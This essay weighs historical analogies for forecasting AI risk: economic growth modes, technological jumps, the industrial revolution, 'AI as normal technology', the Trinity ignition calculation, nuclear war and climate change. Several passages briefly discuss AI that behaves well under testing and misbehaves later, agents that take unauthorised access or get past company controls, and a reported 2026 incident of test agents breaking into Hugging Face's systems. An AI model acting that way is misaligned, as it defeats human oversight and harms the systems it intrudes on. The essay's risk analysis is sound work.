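The forecast of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks looks precise because the two speed-up factors are close together, but two numbers can easily be close by chance. Statisticians allow for this with a prediction interval, which is wider when there are fewer past cases. If both factors are random draws from the same bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 95 per cent prediction interval for a third draw runs from about a half to about 68,000. The next mode's doubling time could then be anywhere from 49 minutes to 12 years, which would be slower than industry in Hanson's model.

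Hanson had a third factor, from an earlier era in which the largest animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew about 152 times as fast as those brains. Including this factor narrows the interval to roughly 40 to 760, or a doubling time of between eight weeks and three days. But doing so treats the evolution of brains as an earlier kind of economy, and Hanson noted that the two are not directly comparable.

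The model also fits the present poorly. The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. Hanson explained this by placing the world in the middle of a slow transition, with the old and new modes contributing equally in 2020. Growth at that point would be the average of the two modes' rates, so the economy would double about every 12.5 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

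Hanson also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponential terms. Its average error was 1.8 per cent, against 1.7 per cent for the model he preferred, so the data hardly favour either. Yet the simpler model gives a next doubling time of anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. The December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* states only that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century.

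Economists infer the earliest output from population, assuming that nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, and infer the earliest populations partly from genetics. Hanson used an estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago. Growth from there to the 4 million alive when farming began takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The growth figure for the hunting era rests almost entirely on this calculation, which cannot show whether growth was steady in between. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson conceded that data on the early eras are "pretty poor". A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* who had published his own model doubted that fancy mathematics gave more insight here than a verbal argument.

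There may not have been separate modes in the first place. The research group AI Impacts, in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), reports that on a very crude plot of output against doubling time the industrial revolution falls almost exactly on the long-run trend. Roodman fitted a single curve, in which the growth rate rises smoothly with the size of the economy:

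growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is world output, s is a constant and B measures how strongly size affects growth. Roodman estimated B at 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power of 0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes 68 per cent as long. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years, so the next would take 13 years, the one after that 9, and so on. This endless series of future doublings would take about 41 years in total, so output would become infinite in about 2060. In Roodman's full model, which includes random shocks, the median date is 2047.

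Output cannot become infinite, so the pattern must end first. Roodman recounts that in 1960 three researchers fitted the same kind of curve to world population and projected that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead slowed to about 1 per cent a year. Roodman thinks his own result suggests that the world economy is less stable than it looks and could either surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

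By contrast, output per person in the United States has grown by about 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, without speeding up when electricity, cars and computers arrived. Roodman argues that it is risky to assume growth will stay this steady, because economists have no simple theory of why it has been. *A note on historical economic growth* observes that Hanson's modes and Roodman's curve both imply dramatic acceleration this century, but concedes that there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern. The safest inference is that steady growth may not continue, since the rate has changed enormously before. That is a good reason to take a third transition seriously, but it gives almost no information about how fast one would be.

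### How often technologies jump ahead

A larger sample exists for individual technologies. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts set out to count how often progress had jumped ahead of its trend. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record of 600 units had been rising by 2 a year and a new machine reached 800 five years later, that would be 100 years of progress in 5, or a jump of 95 years.

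AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions and ended up with 38 trends in some 21 fields, from the height of buildings to the cost of ginning cotton, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of 10 years or more, and 15 had one of at least 100 years. Many of these jumps were in patchy data that made the earlier trend hard to tell. After the researchers set those aside, ten events remained that had clearly produced a jump of at least 100 years in some measure. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one such jump.

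This figure is too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They offer it as a loose upper limit. Large jumps are still common enough that past experience doesn't rule one out in AI, though they are rare in any particular decade. The average trend had about 0.001 large, clear jumps a year, or roughly a 1 per cent chance in ten years, but long stretches of ancient history with few data points pull that average down.

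The individual cases are more useful than the average. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aeroplanes got faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. In 1919 one crossed it about four times as fast as the best liners. Someone who had tracked the speed and range of aircraft separately could have seen the jump coming. AI agents might make a similar jump in a job where they are useless until they can complete every step.

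A jump in a technical measure may also change very little. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put message speed about two thousand years ahead of its trend, but it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words and failed after about a month. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and ran at a loss for years. Penicillin did not abruptly change the trend in American deaths from syphilis.

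Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither jumped ahead by even ten years' worth of progress. One was the rating of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. This is mildly reassuring about sudden leaps. But chess programs overtook the human world champion during that period, so steady progress can still take machines past people.

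### The people who lived through the transitions

The population grew much faster after people began farming, which looks like a success on Hanson's graph, but farming was less obviously good for the people themselves. In many regions, the skeletons of early farmers are shorter than those of the hunters before them, and have more tooth decay and more signs of anaemia and infection. Farmers ate a narrower diet and lived crowded together with their animals and waste.

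Anthropologists still argue about how much worse farmers' health was. Many diseases mark bone only if a person lives with them for a long time, so a damaged skeleton may belong to somebody who survived an illness that killed others before it could mark their bones. This is another case of survivorship bias, and it may make the farmers look sicker than they were. Even so, there is little skeletal evidence that farming soon made ordinary people healthier.

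Wage records exist for industrial Britain. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by about 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only about 12 per cent. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, reports Allen's finding that wages began to keep pace with output only after the middle of the nineteenth century, so someone who started work in 1780 could have spent a whole career working before that happened.

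Another economic historian, Nicholas Crafts, later revised this picture. Where Allen had compared wages with the prices of what workers bought, Crafts compared them with the prices of what workers produced. He found that wages had roughly kept up with output per worker and that labour's share of national income had changed little. A family's wages still bought little more than before, but on this view that was because the gains from the new machines were modest, not because employers kept most of them. That fits Crafts's earlier finding, which Kishtainy also describes, that steam power did little for British productivity before 1830.

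Some workers fared worse than the averages suggest. When the spinning jenny made yarn cheap in the 1760s, demand for cloth rose and so did weavers' wages. Then factory owners mechanised weaving too. In the 1840s, Friedrich Engels described hand-loom weavers in Manchester who worked 18 hours a day for collapsing pay. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain such reversals by two effects: displacement, in which machines take over tasks that people used to do, and reinstatement, in which new technology creates tasks that people do better than machines. Displacement dominated in early industrial Britain. Reinstatement grew strong only later, as firms hired engineers, telephone operators and others for new kinds of jobs. AI could weaken reinstatement if it learned the new tasks as fast as people did, and displaced workers would then be closer to the position of the horses that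 tractors replaced.

So a pessimist can accept that AI resembles the farming and industrial revolutions and take no comfort from it. People who call technology good on the whole usually compare the world before a transition with the world long after it, which leaves out the generations in between. This omission matters because the people alive when a transition begins decide whether to allow it, and the prosperity of their great-grandchildren may not compensate them.

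The argument is weaker as a forecast. Vaccines and clean water helped people almost from the start, so harm is not the general rule for new technology, and a list of only farming and factories selects for harmful cases. It is also hard to separate the effects of industry from what was happening anyway, because Britain's population was growing quickly and cities had been deadly for centuries before they had factories. The inference that AI's bad period will be a hundred times shorter than industry's, and perhaps more intense, uses Hanson's method with only one ratio instead of two. That ratio compares farming's ten thousand years of poorer health with industry's roughly one hundred years of misery.

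Neither transition came close to wiping out humanity. The population has grown from a few million before farming to about eight billion now. These cases therefore support a forecast of serious and lasting harm much better than one of extinction. However, they do not rule out extinction, because ploughs and steam engines could not choose their own actions.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew a more hopeful lesson from the same history. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they do not use "normal" to mean unimportant. They object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *AI as Normal Technology*, 2025).

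*AI as Normal Technology* mainly argues that a technology passes through several stages at different speeds. Narayanan gives an example of each in his slides for the paper. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies then build products on it, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the products, perhaps to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt how they live and work; for example, software might become extremely personal. Fast progress at the first stage does not guarantee fast progress at the last, and Narayanan warns that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful.

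Electricity shows why the last stage can be so slow. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but American factories did not see large gains from electric power until the 1920s. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts connected the shaft to every machine. The machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, regardless of where they came in the production process. Many owners who bought an electric motor simply put it where the engine had been, which saved a little fuel.

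The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use light, single-storey buildings that did not have to hold up a heavy shaft. But these benefits required a new factory and staff who knew how to run it. An owner whose old factory still made money had little reason to knock it down. The delay was due much more to buildings, habits and money already spent than to any fault in the motors.

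Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to meet similar delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. In the meantime, courts, regulators and insurers can learn from small failures. They answer the fear of runaway machines in the same way, arguing that an AI that badly misunderstood its instructions would show it in minor jobs long before anyone put it in charge of something vital. They want governments to focus on making society more resilient to damage from any source, rather than on keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands.

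The argument about minor jobs works well for a clumsy system. It works less well for a system that behaves during testing and misbehaves later, or one that takes access nobody gave it. Good behaviour in small tasks is strong evidence of good behaviour in large ones only if the same causes will produce both, which is hard to check if the systems are unreadable, as Yudkowsky complains.

Since then the two have defended the thesis more than they have changed it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people. They suggested that one underwhelming model should not change anyone's mind, since the thesis never depended on models ceasing to improve. That position is consistent, but they also described their view as almost tautological, and a claim that is nearly true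 by definition cannot be used to predict how many years AI will take to spread.

Kapoor and Narayanan's work in 2026 is easier to test. In February, the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) announced a paper they wrote with others, which proposes measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged behind. Suppose one agent always succeeds at the same nine tasks out of ten, while another fails at random one time in ten on all of them. Both are 90 per cent accurate, but a firm can leave the first agent alone with its nine tasks, while it has to check everything the second one does. If reliability keeps lagging, adoption will be slower than accuracy scores suggest. If it catches up, one of the main reasons to expect a long delay will disappear. In June, Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter still described AI as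 "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

### Whether AI could do the work of adoption

Critics doubt that the comparison with electricity holds. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that people like the "normal technology" thesis mainly because they want it to be true, and admits to wanting it too. Even if that is so, it doesn't affect whether the thesis is right.

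A more serious objection is that AI could do much of the work of its own adoption. People had to redesign factories around electric motors and train the staff, but an AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, draft the new procedures and explain them to employees at any hour. Most offices can also reach it over the internet connection they already have. If most of the forty-year delay with electricity was spent on this kind of work, a better AI would be adopted faster, and the stages that Narayanan and Kapoor separate would begin to overlap.

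An AI agent would not remove every delay. People would still have to decide who pays when the agent makes a mistake. Factories, hospitals and power lines would still take time to build, and managers may not want to hand over the work that justifies their jobs. Kishtainy reports that the economist William Nordhaus devised tests for whether economic growth was heading for a singularity and found most of the conditions far from met, because so much of the economy is physical. To take over completely, AI would have to learn work such as cutting hair and soothing toddlers.

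The evidence on speed is mixed. Kishtainy wrote in December 2025 that AI had raised productivity only modestly so far. He expected it to do so faster than earlier technologies, because computers had already raised productivity faster than steam did. Anthropic is about as favourable a case for rapid adoption as there is, since its staff build the tool and work mostly in software. Even there, the need for people to review code has limited the gains, much as old factory layouts limited the gains from electric motors. But Anthropic reached that point in a few years, and it can try new ways of working without rebuilding a factory.

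Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, suggests a practical way to tell which picture is right. If schools, labour markets and laws adapt to AI within years, it is behaving like earlier technologies, and if AI overwhelms them within months, it is not. Makrehchi leans towards the first answer because past upheavals, from the printing press to nuclear weapons, all eventually became governable. He includes the exchange of crops, animals and diseases that followed Columbus, which he says states and markets absorbed, but most of the people then living in the Americas did not survive it.

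Slow adoption also protects people only from the AI they themselves would use. A hospital can avoid an AI's prescribing mistakes by not letting it prescribe drugs until the AI has a long record of safe use. Hugging Face had no such choice in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into its systems. For an AI that can act over the internet, the danger may begin at the first of Narayanan's four stages, when only its developer is using it and no other institution has had a chance to adapt.

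## The atomic bomb

Some of the builders of the atomic bomb feared that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. Nobody had ever set off a nuclear explosion, so they had no past cases to count, and a mistake would have left no second try. The bomb resembled what people now fear from AI in both respects. But the physicists were able to work out an answer before the test from what they knew about atomic nuclei.

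### Igniting the atmosphere

Light nuclei release energy when they fuse, as they do in the Sun. Because nuclei repel each other, they fuse only if they collide at great speed, which takes enormous heat. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, but in 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether it might also heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen, which makes up almost four fifths of the atmosphere. If each patch of fusing air heated the next one enough to fuse as well, the reaction would spread around the world.

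According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the worry to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who headed the bomb project's theoretical division. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders, who later recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk.

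Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that burning air would not gain energy faster than it lost it, and the project went ahead with the Trinity test in July 1945. James Conant, a senior official watching the test, thought for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire.

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in Los Alamos report LA-602 in August 1946. That was a year after the test, so the earlier calculations may have differed in detail. The argument has four steps.

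1. Find the most dangerous reaction. Oxygen nuclei are more stable than nitrogen nuclei and would yield much less energy, so the authors concentrated on nitrogen fusing with nitrogen. They also considered hydrogen, in case an explosion over the sea threw up clouds of steam.

2. Exaggerate the energy gained. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the authors assumed a rate that was probably far too high.

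3. Calculate the energy lost. In very hot air, electrons give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without heating the next patch.

4. Divide the loss by the gain. The authors called the result the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools faster than it burns and the fire goes out.

The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb far larger than any then planned. In such a large volume of hot air, the escaping radiation would also have carried off extra energy by colliding with electrons, making the reaction harder to sustain.

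The report contains no probability. The estimate of three in a million often credited to the scientists comes from a 1959 magazine interview with Compton. The report instead gives a ratio of two energies, and there were good reasons to think the calculation erred on the safe side. Even so, the report concludes that the air might burn in some less simple way, and it recommends further work because the argument was complex and had too little experimental support.

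### The Castle Bravo test

Los Alamos got a later calculation badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, its scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons, two and a half times the middle of that range.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium. The designers relied on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated the heavier lithium-7 as inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and therefore more fusion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

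*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) classifies this as a failure of the model. The designers understood the relevant theory and knew the stakes were high, but left out an important reaction.

An error as large as Bravo's could have overturned the atmosphere calculation at its weakest point, where the safety factor was 1.6. If burning nitrogen had released two and a half times as much energy as the calculation assumed, that factor would have fallen to 0.64, and the fire would have spread. The comparison is rough, because a bomb's yield differs from the rate at which air burns, and no bomb of the time could have made the air hot enough to reach that weakest point. Bravo's designers were also trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas the atmosphere calculation deliberately exaggerated the danger. But exaggerating the reactions included in a calculation offers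 little protection against one that was left out.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues express this problem as a formula. X stands for the catastrophe, and A means that the argument for safety is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe given that the argument is sound. A safety report gives only this probability, because it cannot fully allow for its own mistakes. People want to know P(X), which also includes the chance that the argument is wrong and the catastrophe happens anyway.

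Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total. A second argument would help much more if it were just as reliable as the first and completely independent of it. The chance of both failing would then be one in a million, and the total risk would drop to about two in a billion.

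The atmosphere calculation later received some support. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, calculated what it would take to make the oceans burn. They found that seawater would need about twenty times as much deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) as it has, and that even then igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. This check was not fully independent because it relied on much of the same physics.

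The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They put the rate of drug dose errors in hospitals, where a mistake can kill, at about 1 to 2 per cent.

Their main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet. The safety case rested partly on the fact that similar collisions happen all the time in space, and the Earth and Moon have survived. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in this reasoning, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet that has survived, however rare such planets are. They repaired the argument and put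 the risk at less than one in a trillion a year. The flaw had left the risk uncertain but did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

The formula raises an estimate only if the estimate is very low. Some people argue that disaster from AI is likely, and the formula lowers their estimates. Suppose someone argues that the risk is 90 per cent, but there is an even chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk is 5 per cent. The total risk is then 0.45 + 0.025, or 47.5 per cent. Doubt about the argument nearly halves the estimate, but the risk is still far too high to ignore.

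### Applying the same discipline to AI

The September 2026 Homeland Security News Wire commentary *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* presents the atmosphere calculation as an example for people who warn about AI to follow. It accepts that possibilities such as Amodei's botnet deserve serious investigation. But it objects that the severity of an outcome is little guide to its probability, and that once extinction is among the outcomes being weighed, almost any sacrifice to prevent it comes to seem tolerable. It recommends assessing separately what AI systems have shown they can do, how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

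This is good advice, but the history does not support the slogan in the title. In 1942 Teller had no extraordinary evidence, only a possible mechanism, but that was enough to make his colleagues investigate. The people who wanted to explode the bomb then had to show that it was safe, and nobody asked Teller to prove that it would ignite the atmosphere.

The philosopher Huw Price defends this way of assigning the burden of proof in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that the worse a potential disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously, so anyone who wants to set aside a warning of extinction has to be very sure. Some critics object that this rule would forbid almost anything, since people can imagine a catastrophe that might follow from any action. Price accepts that this is a reasonable point in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because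 the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

A bigger difficulty is that AI researchers have no comparable equation to solve. The physicists were studying a single process whose gains and losses they could measure in the same units. Known physics also helps forecast climate change. The risk from an AI system depends on what it has learned to pursue, what it can do and how people respond, and no theory combines these into a number. An AI model, unlike nitrogen, may also behave differently when it is being tested.

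Price regards the lack of objective probabilities as a difference of degree. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather affected the rubber seals in its booster rockets. NASA managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. Nobody had run a large trial to find out which figure was right, but the managers still had to choose between launching and delaying. Price concludes that people facing such decisions have to work with rough expert judgements.

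He is right that we shouldn't ignore a risk just because we lack an equation for it. But the engineers who opposed the launch worked for the company that supplied the seals, and they could say which part would fail and in what weather. Few warnings about AI are that specific, so giving one a probability is less informative.

In 2025 Tegmark proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a very advanced system, which he called the Compton constant. The formula for flawed arguments shows that this figure would mean little by itself. If a company reported a risk of one in a million, but there was a 10 per cent chance that its argument was flawed and a 1 per cent chance of disaster in that case, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the argument was flawed.

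The proposal could still be useful if it made companies publish their reasoning. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team assess a risk while another tries to show that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work in turn. They also suggest checking whether the same argument correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. A company that claims its controls almost never fail could forecast how often its agents will get past them in minor ways, and outside evaluators could count how often this happens. Researchers can also take precautions without a numerical estimate of the risk, as biologists did after the 1975 Asilomar meeting on gene splicing.

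### Eighty years without nuclear war

The bomb also created a slower danger, nuclear war, that no calculation has ruled out. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. That is some evidence that humanity can manage even its most dangerous inventions, but how strong it is depends on the level of risk a person wants to rule out.

| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of eighty years without one |
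|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 45% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% |

Eighty years without a nuclear war are strong evidence against a risk of 5 per cent a year. But they are only about twice as likely if the risk is 0.1 per cent a year as if it is 1 per cent, so they do little to distinguish between those two. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war in the next eighty years would still be about 55 per cent.

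Near misses provide some of the missing information. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a real attack would involve many more, and he did not trust the new system. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

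Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war in 1983, because he had no authority to launch missiles and his superiors might have doubted the warning too. But counting only wars would treat 1983 as an ordinary peaceful year. If ten such alarms had each carried a 5 per cent chance of war, the chance of escaping every time would have been 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. Nobody knows how many alarms there were or how risky each one was, but those numbers matter more than the fact that no nuclear war has happened yet.

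Survivorship bias can make the record look even better. If 1,000 planets like Earth each had a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war over eighty years, we would expect war on 500 of them. If nuclear war killed everyone nine times out of ten, 450 of those planets would have nobody left and 50 would have survivors. Historians would then remain on 550 planets, and only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, would have a nuclear war in their records. Historians who pooled those records would estimate the risk at 9 per cent instead of 50.

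Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) studied this effect for asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars in *Anthropic Shadow*. They concluded that observed frequencies systematically understate the risk of catastrophes that leave no observers. Philosophers dispute how far such reasoning applies to a single planet, since safe planets also end up with more observers.

The deadlier the catastrophe, the larger the bias. If a nuclear war killed everyone only one time in a hundred, historians would remain on 995 of the 1,000 planets. They would find a war in their records on 495 of those, almost 50 per cent, so the bias would nearly vanish. Most nuclear wars would probably leave some survivors, so the long peace is mainly evidence of good management or ordinary luck.

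The conditions that produced this record are also changing. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, including with smaller weapons meant to be "more usable" in regional wars. If they do, the past eighty years would be a poor guide to future risk, even if researchers knew exactly how dangerous those years had been.

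### Nuclear lessons for governing AI

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Many researchers still use them. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover early efforts to control the bomb, strategy between rival states, international agreements and domestic safety rules.

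Hatz found that many authors draw on nuclear history without wanting to copy nuclear policy. Some borrow concepts, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction does in adapting the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Under this proposal, if rival states can sabotage each other's AI projects, each may be unwilling to risk trying to dominate the others with superintelligence. Other authors look for mistakes to avoid. Because Soviet spies got secrets out of Los Alamos, one author infers that an AI developer should not assume its rivals are far behind and leave safety work until the last moment. Still others cite bold proposals from the 1940s to argue that equally bold ones for AI deserve consideration.

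The works also describe the limits of the comparison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the first bombs. Inspectors can track uranium much more easily than software. Some works therefore propose controlling the advanced chips that AI needs, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. However, chips do not give off radiation that would help inspectors find them. Once a trained model is released, other people can run it without repeating the training, and nuclear technology has no direct equivalent. Governments also have no shared view of AI's dangers like the one they had of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

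Hatz argues that such differences can make the comparison more useful, because discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it makes the analogy easy to defend, because similarities and differences both count in its favour. The review also included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so it was very unlikely to find that the history was useless. Even if the comparison helps people think of policies, it is not evidence of how dangerous AI is.

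The most ambitious proposal of the 1940s was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in 1946. Nations would have handed nuclear technology to an international body, which would have controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Historians cited in Hatz's review blame the plan's failure on growing hostility between the superpowers, fears about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. The Soviet Union, which did not test its first bomb until 1949, saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

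The superpowers did later agree on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. By then each could destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from more countries. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the leading powers share an idea of what would make their rivalry stable and see that restraint would benefit them all. Reaching that point with nuclear weapons took more than twenty years, while Amodei's warning about AI agents covers only the next 6 to 12 months.

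## Climate change

Climate change is the danger people most often compare with AI in public debate. Both dangers are by-products of something people want, and both could harm people who gained nothing from it. Scientists also predicted today's warming decades in advance, although nothing like it had happened in human history, which is evidence against the idea that nobody can forecast a danger without a precedent.

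### Who compares the two

Geoffrey Hinton compared AI with climate change in May 2023, soon after he left Google so that he could speak freely. He said AI might prove a "more urgent" threat to humanity (Reuters, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). He did not want to devalue climate change, which he also called a huge risk, but he thought people at least knew the remedy for it. They should "just stop burning carbon", he said, whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (Daniel, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*, 2023).

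An equally simple remedy for AI would be to stop training more powerful models. Hinton dismissed even a pause as "utterly unrealistic", and pointed out that China would carry on if the United States stopped. Giving up all coal, oil and gas at once would be just as unrealistic. Climate policy can still make progress because substitutes such as solar panels supply electricity without the carbon dioxide. Nobody yet knows how to provide the benefits of very capable AI along with good evidence that people can control it, so Hinton's contrast is fair if he meant this difference.

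Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told The Guardian in October 2023 that the world had taken too long to coordinate a response to climate change and must not repeat that delay with AI (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He was speaking shortly before the first international summit on AI safety. He wanted to begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Later there might be a shared research laboratory modelled on CERN, and perhaps inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He also said that no such analogy was "directly applicable". His comparison is easier to defend than Hinton's because it concerns how slowly governments respond and does not require ranking the two dangers.

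In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord gave his best guesses of the chance that various dangers would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put the chance at 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human values and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Taken literally, these figures make such AI a hundred times as likely as climate change to cause such a catastrophe.

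Ord warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. If the AI figure is three times too high and the climate figure three times too low, the risks are 1 in 30 and 3 in 1,000, and the AI risk is only 11 times the climate risk. If the errors run the other way, it is 900 times the climate risk. *Critical Review of The Precipice* disputes Ord's claim that this century is a time of unprecedented existential risk, and notes that AI accounts for about ten of the seventeen percentage points in his total. The figures also count only existential catastrophes, so they would exclude a century of heat and famine that killed hundreds of millions of people if humanity eventually recovered.

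Four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave no new figures. He explained that he had rounded the old ones, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had changed that much. He thought the risk from climate change had gone down, while developments in AI were mixed. Governments had begun to take AI seriously, but the largest technology companies were now racing each other. He noted that language models, unlike the game-playing programs he had worried about in the book, were not inherently agents.

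In the podcast *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that reinforcement learning had made the models more like agents again, which he found "quite sad". He thought AI was the biggest risk at the moment, especially for this decade, but would not guess what the biggest risk might be in seventy years. He stressed that AI experts still disagree about whether anyone will build such powerful systems and whether they would threaten humanity.

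In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, an essay for Australia's Ethics Centre, Chatonsky (2026) calls climate change the "stronger known risk" and AI the "stronger uncertain-but-potentially-dominant risk". He would treat climate change as an urgent certainty and action on AI as a bet on preventing the worst irreversible outcome. Chatonsky invests in and advises AI companies, so he has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the danger. But "potentially dominant" would describe any terrible danger whose probability nobody knows. That is a reason to find out more about AI, but a government cannot use it to decide how to divide its money.

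### What surveys found in 2026

In October 2026 the French insurer AXA published an Ipsos survey of 4,345 risk experts and 24,000 members of the public. According to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026), AI and big data rose from fourth place to first among the experts, overtaking climate change for the first time. Climate change fell to second. The public still ranked climate change first, but AI rose from seventh to second.

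The experts' ranking is weaker evidence than it sounds. L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années ?* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of the experts came from AXA, and that both the panel and the list of risks changed this year. Respondents picked five of twenty risks according to their likely impact over the next five to ten years. Those who chose AI worried most about human rights, bias and the misuse of data, and then about jobs. Few seem to have had extinction in mind. Ipsos finished its interviews on 24 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before the fires and droughts of July and August.

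Chapman University in California found a similar pattern in a survey of Americans' fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that harm from AI to the political process ranked third and harm to the economy seventh, both above climate change. AI replacing people at work ranked just below climate change. People who used AI a lot worried less, though the reporter could not tell from the data whether familiarity had reassured them or optimists use more technology.

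The British firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that many described AI taking control as a major source of anxiety.

All these surveys measure worry. They help explain why politicians have begun to mention AI and climate change together, but they provide almost no evidence about which is more dangerous, because respondents know little more than anyone else about how either will turn out.

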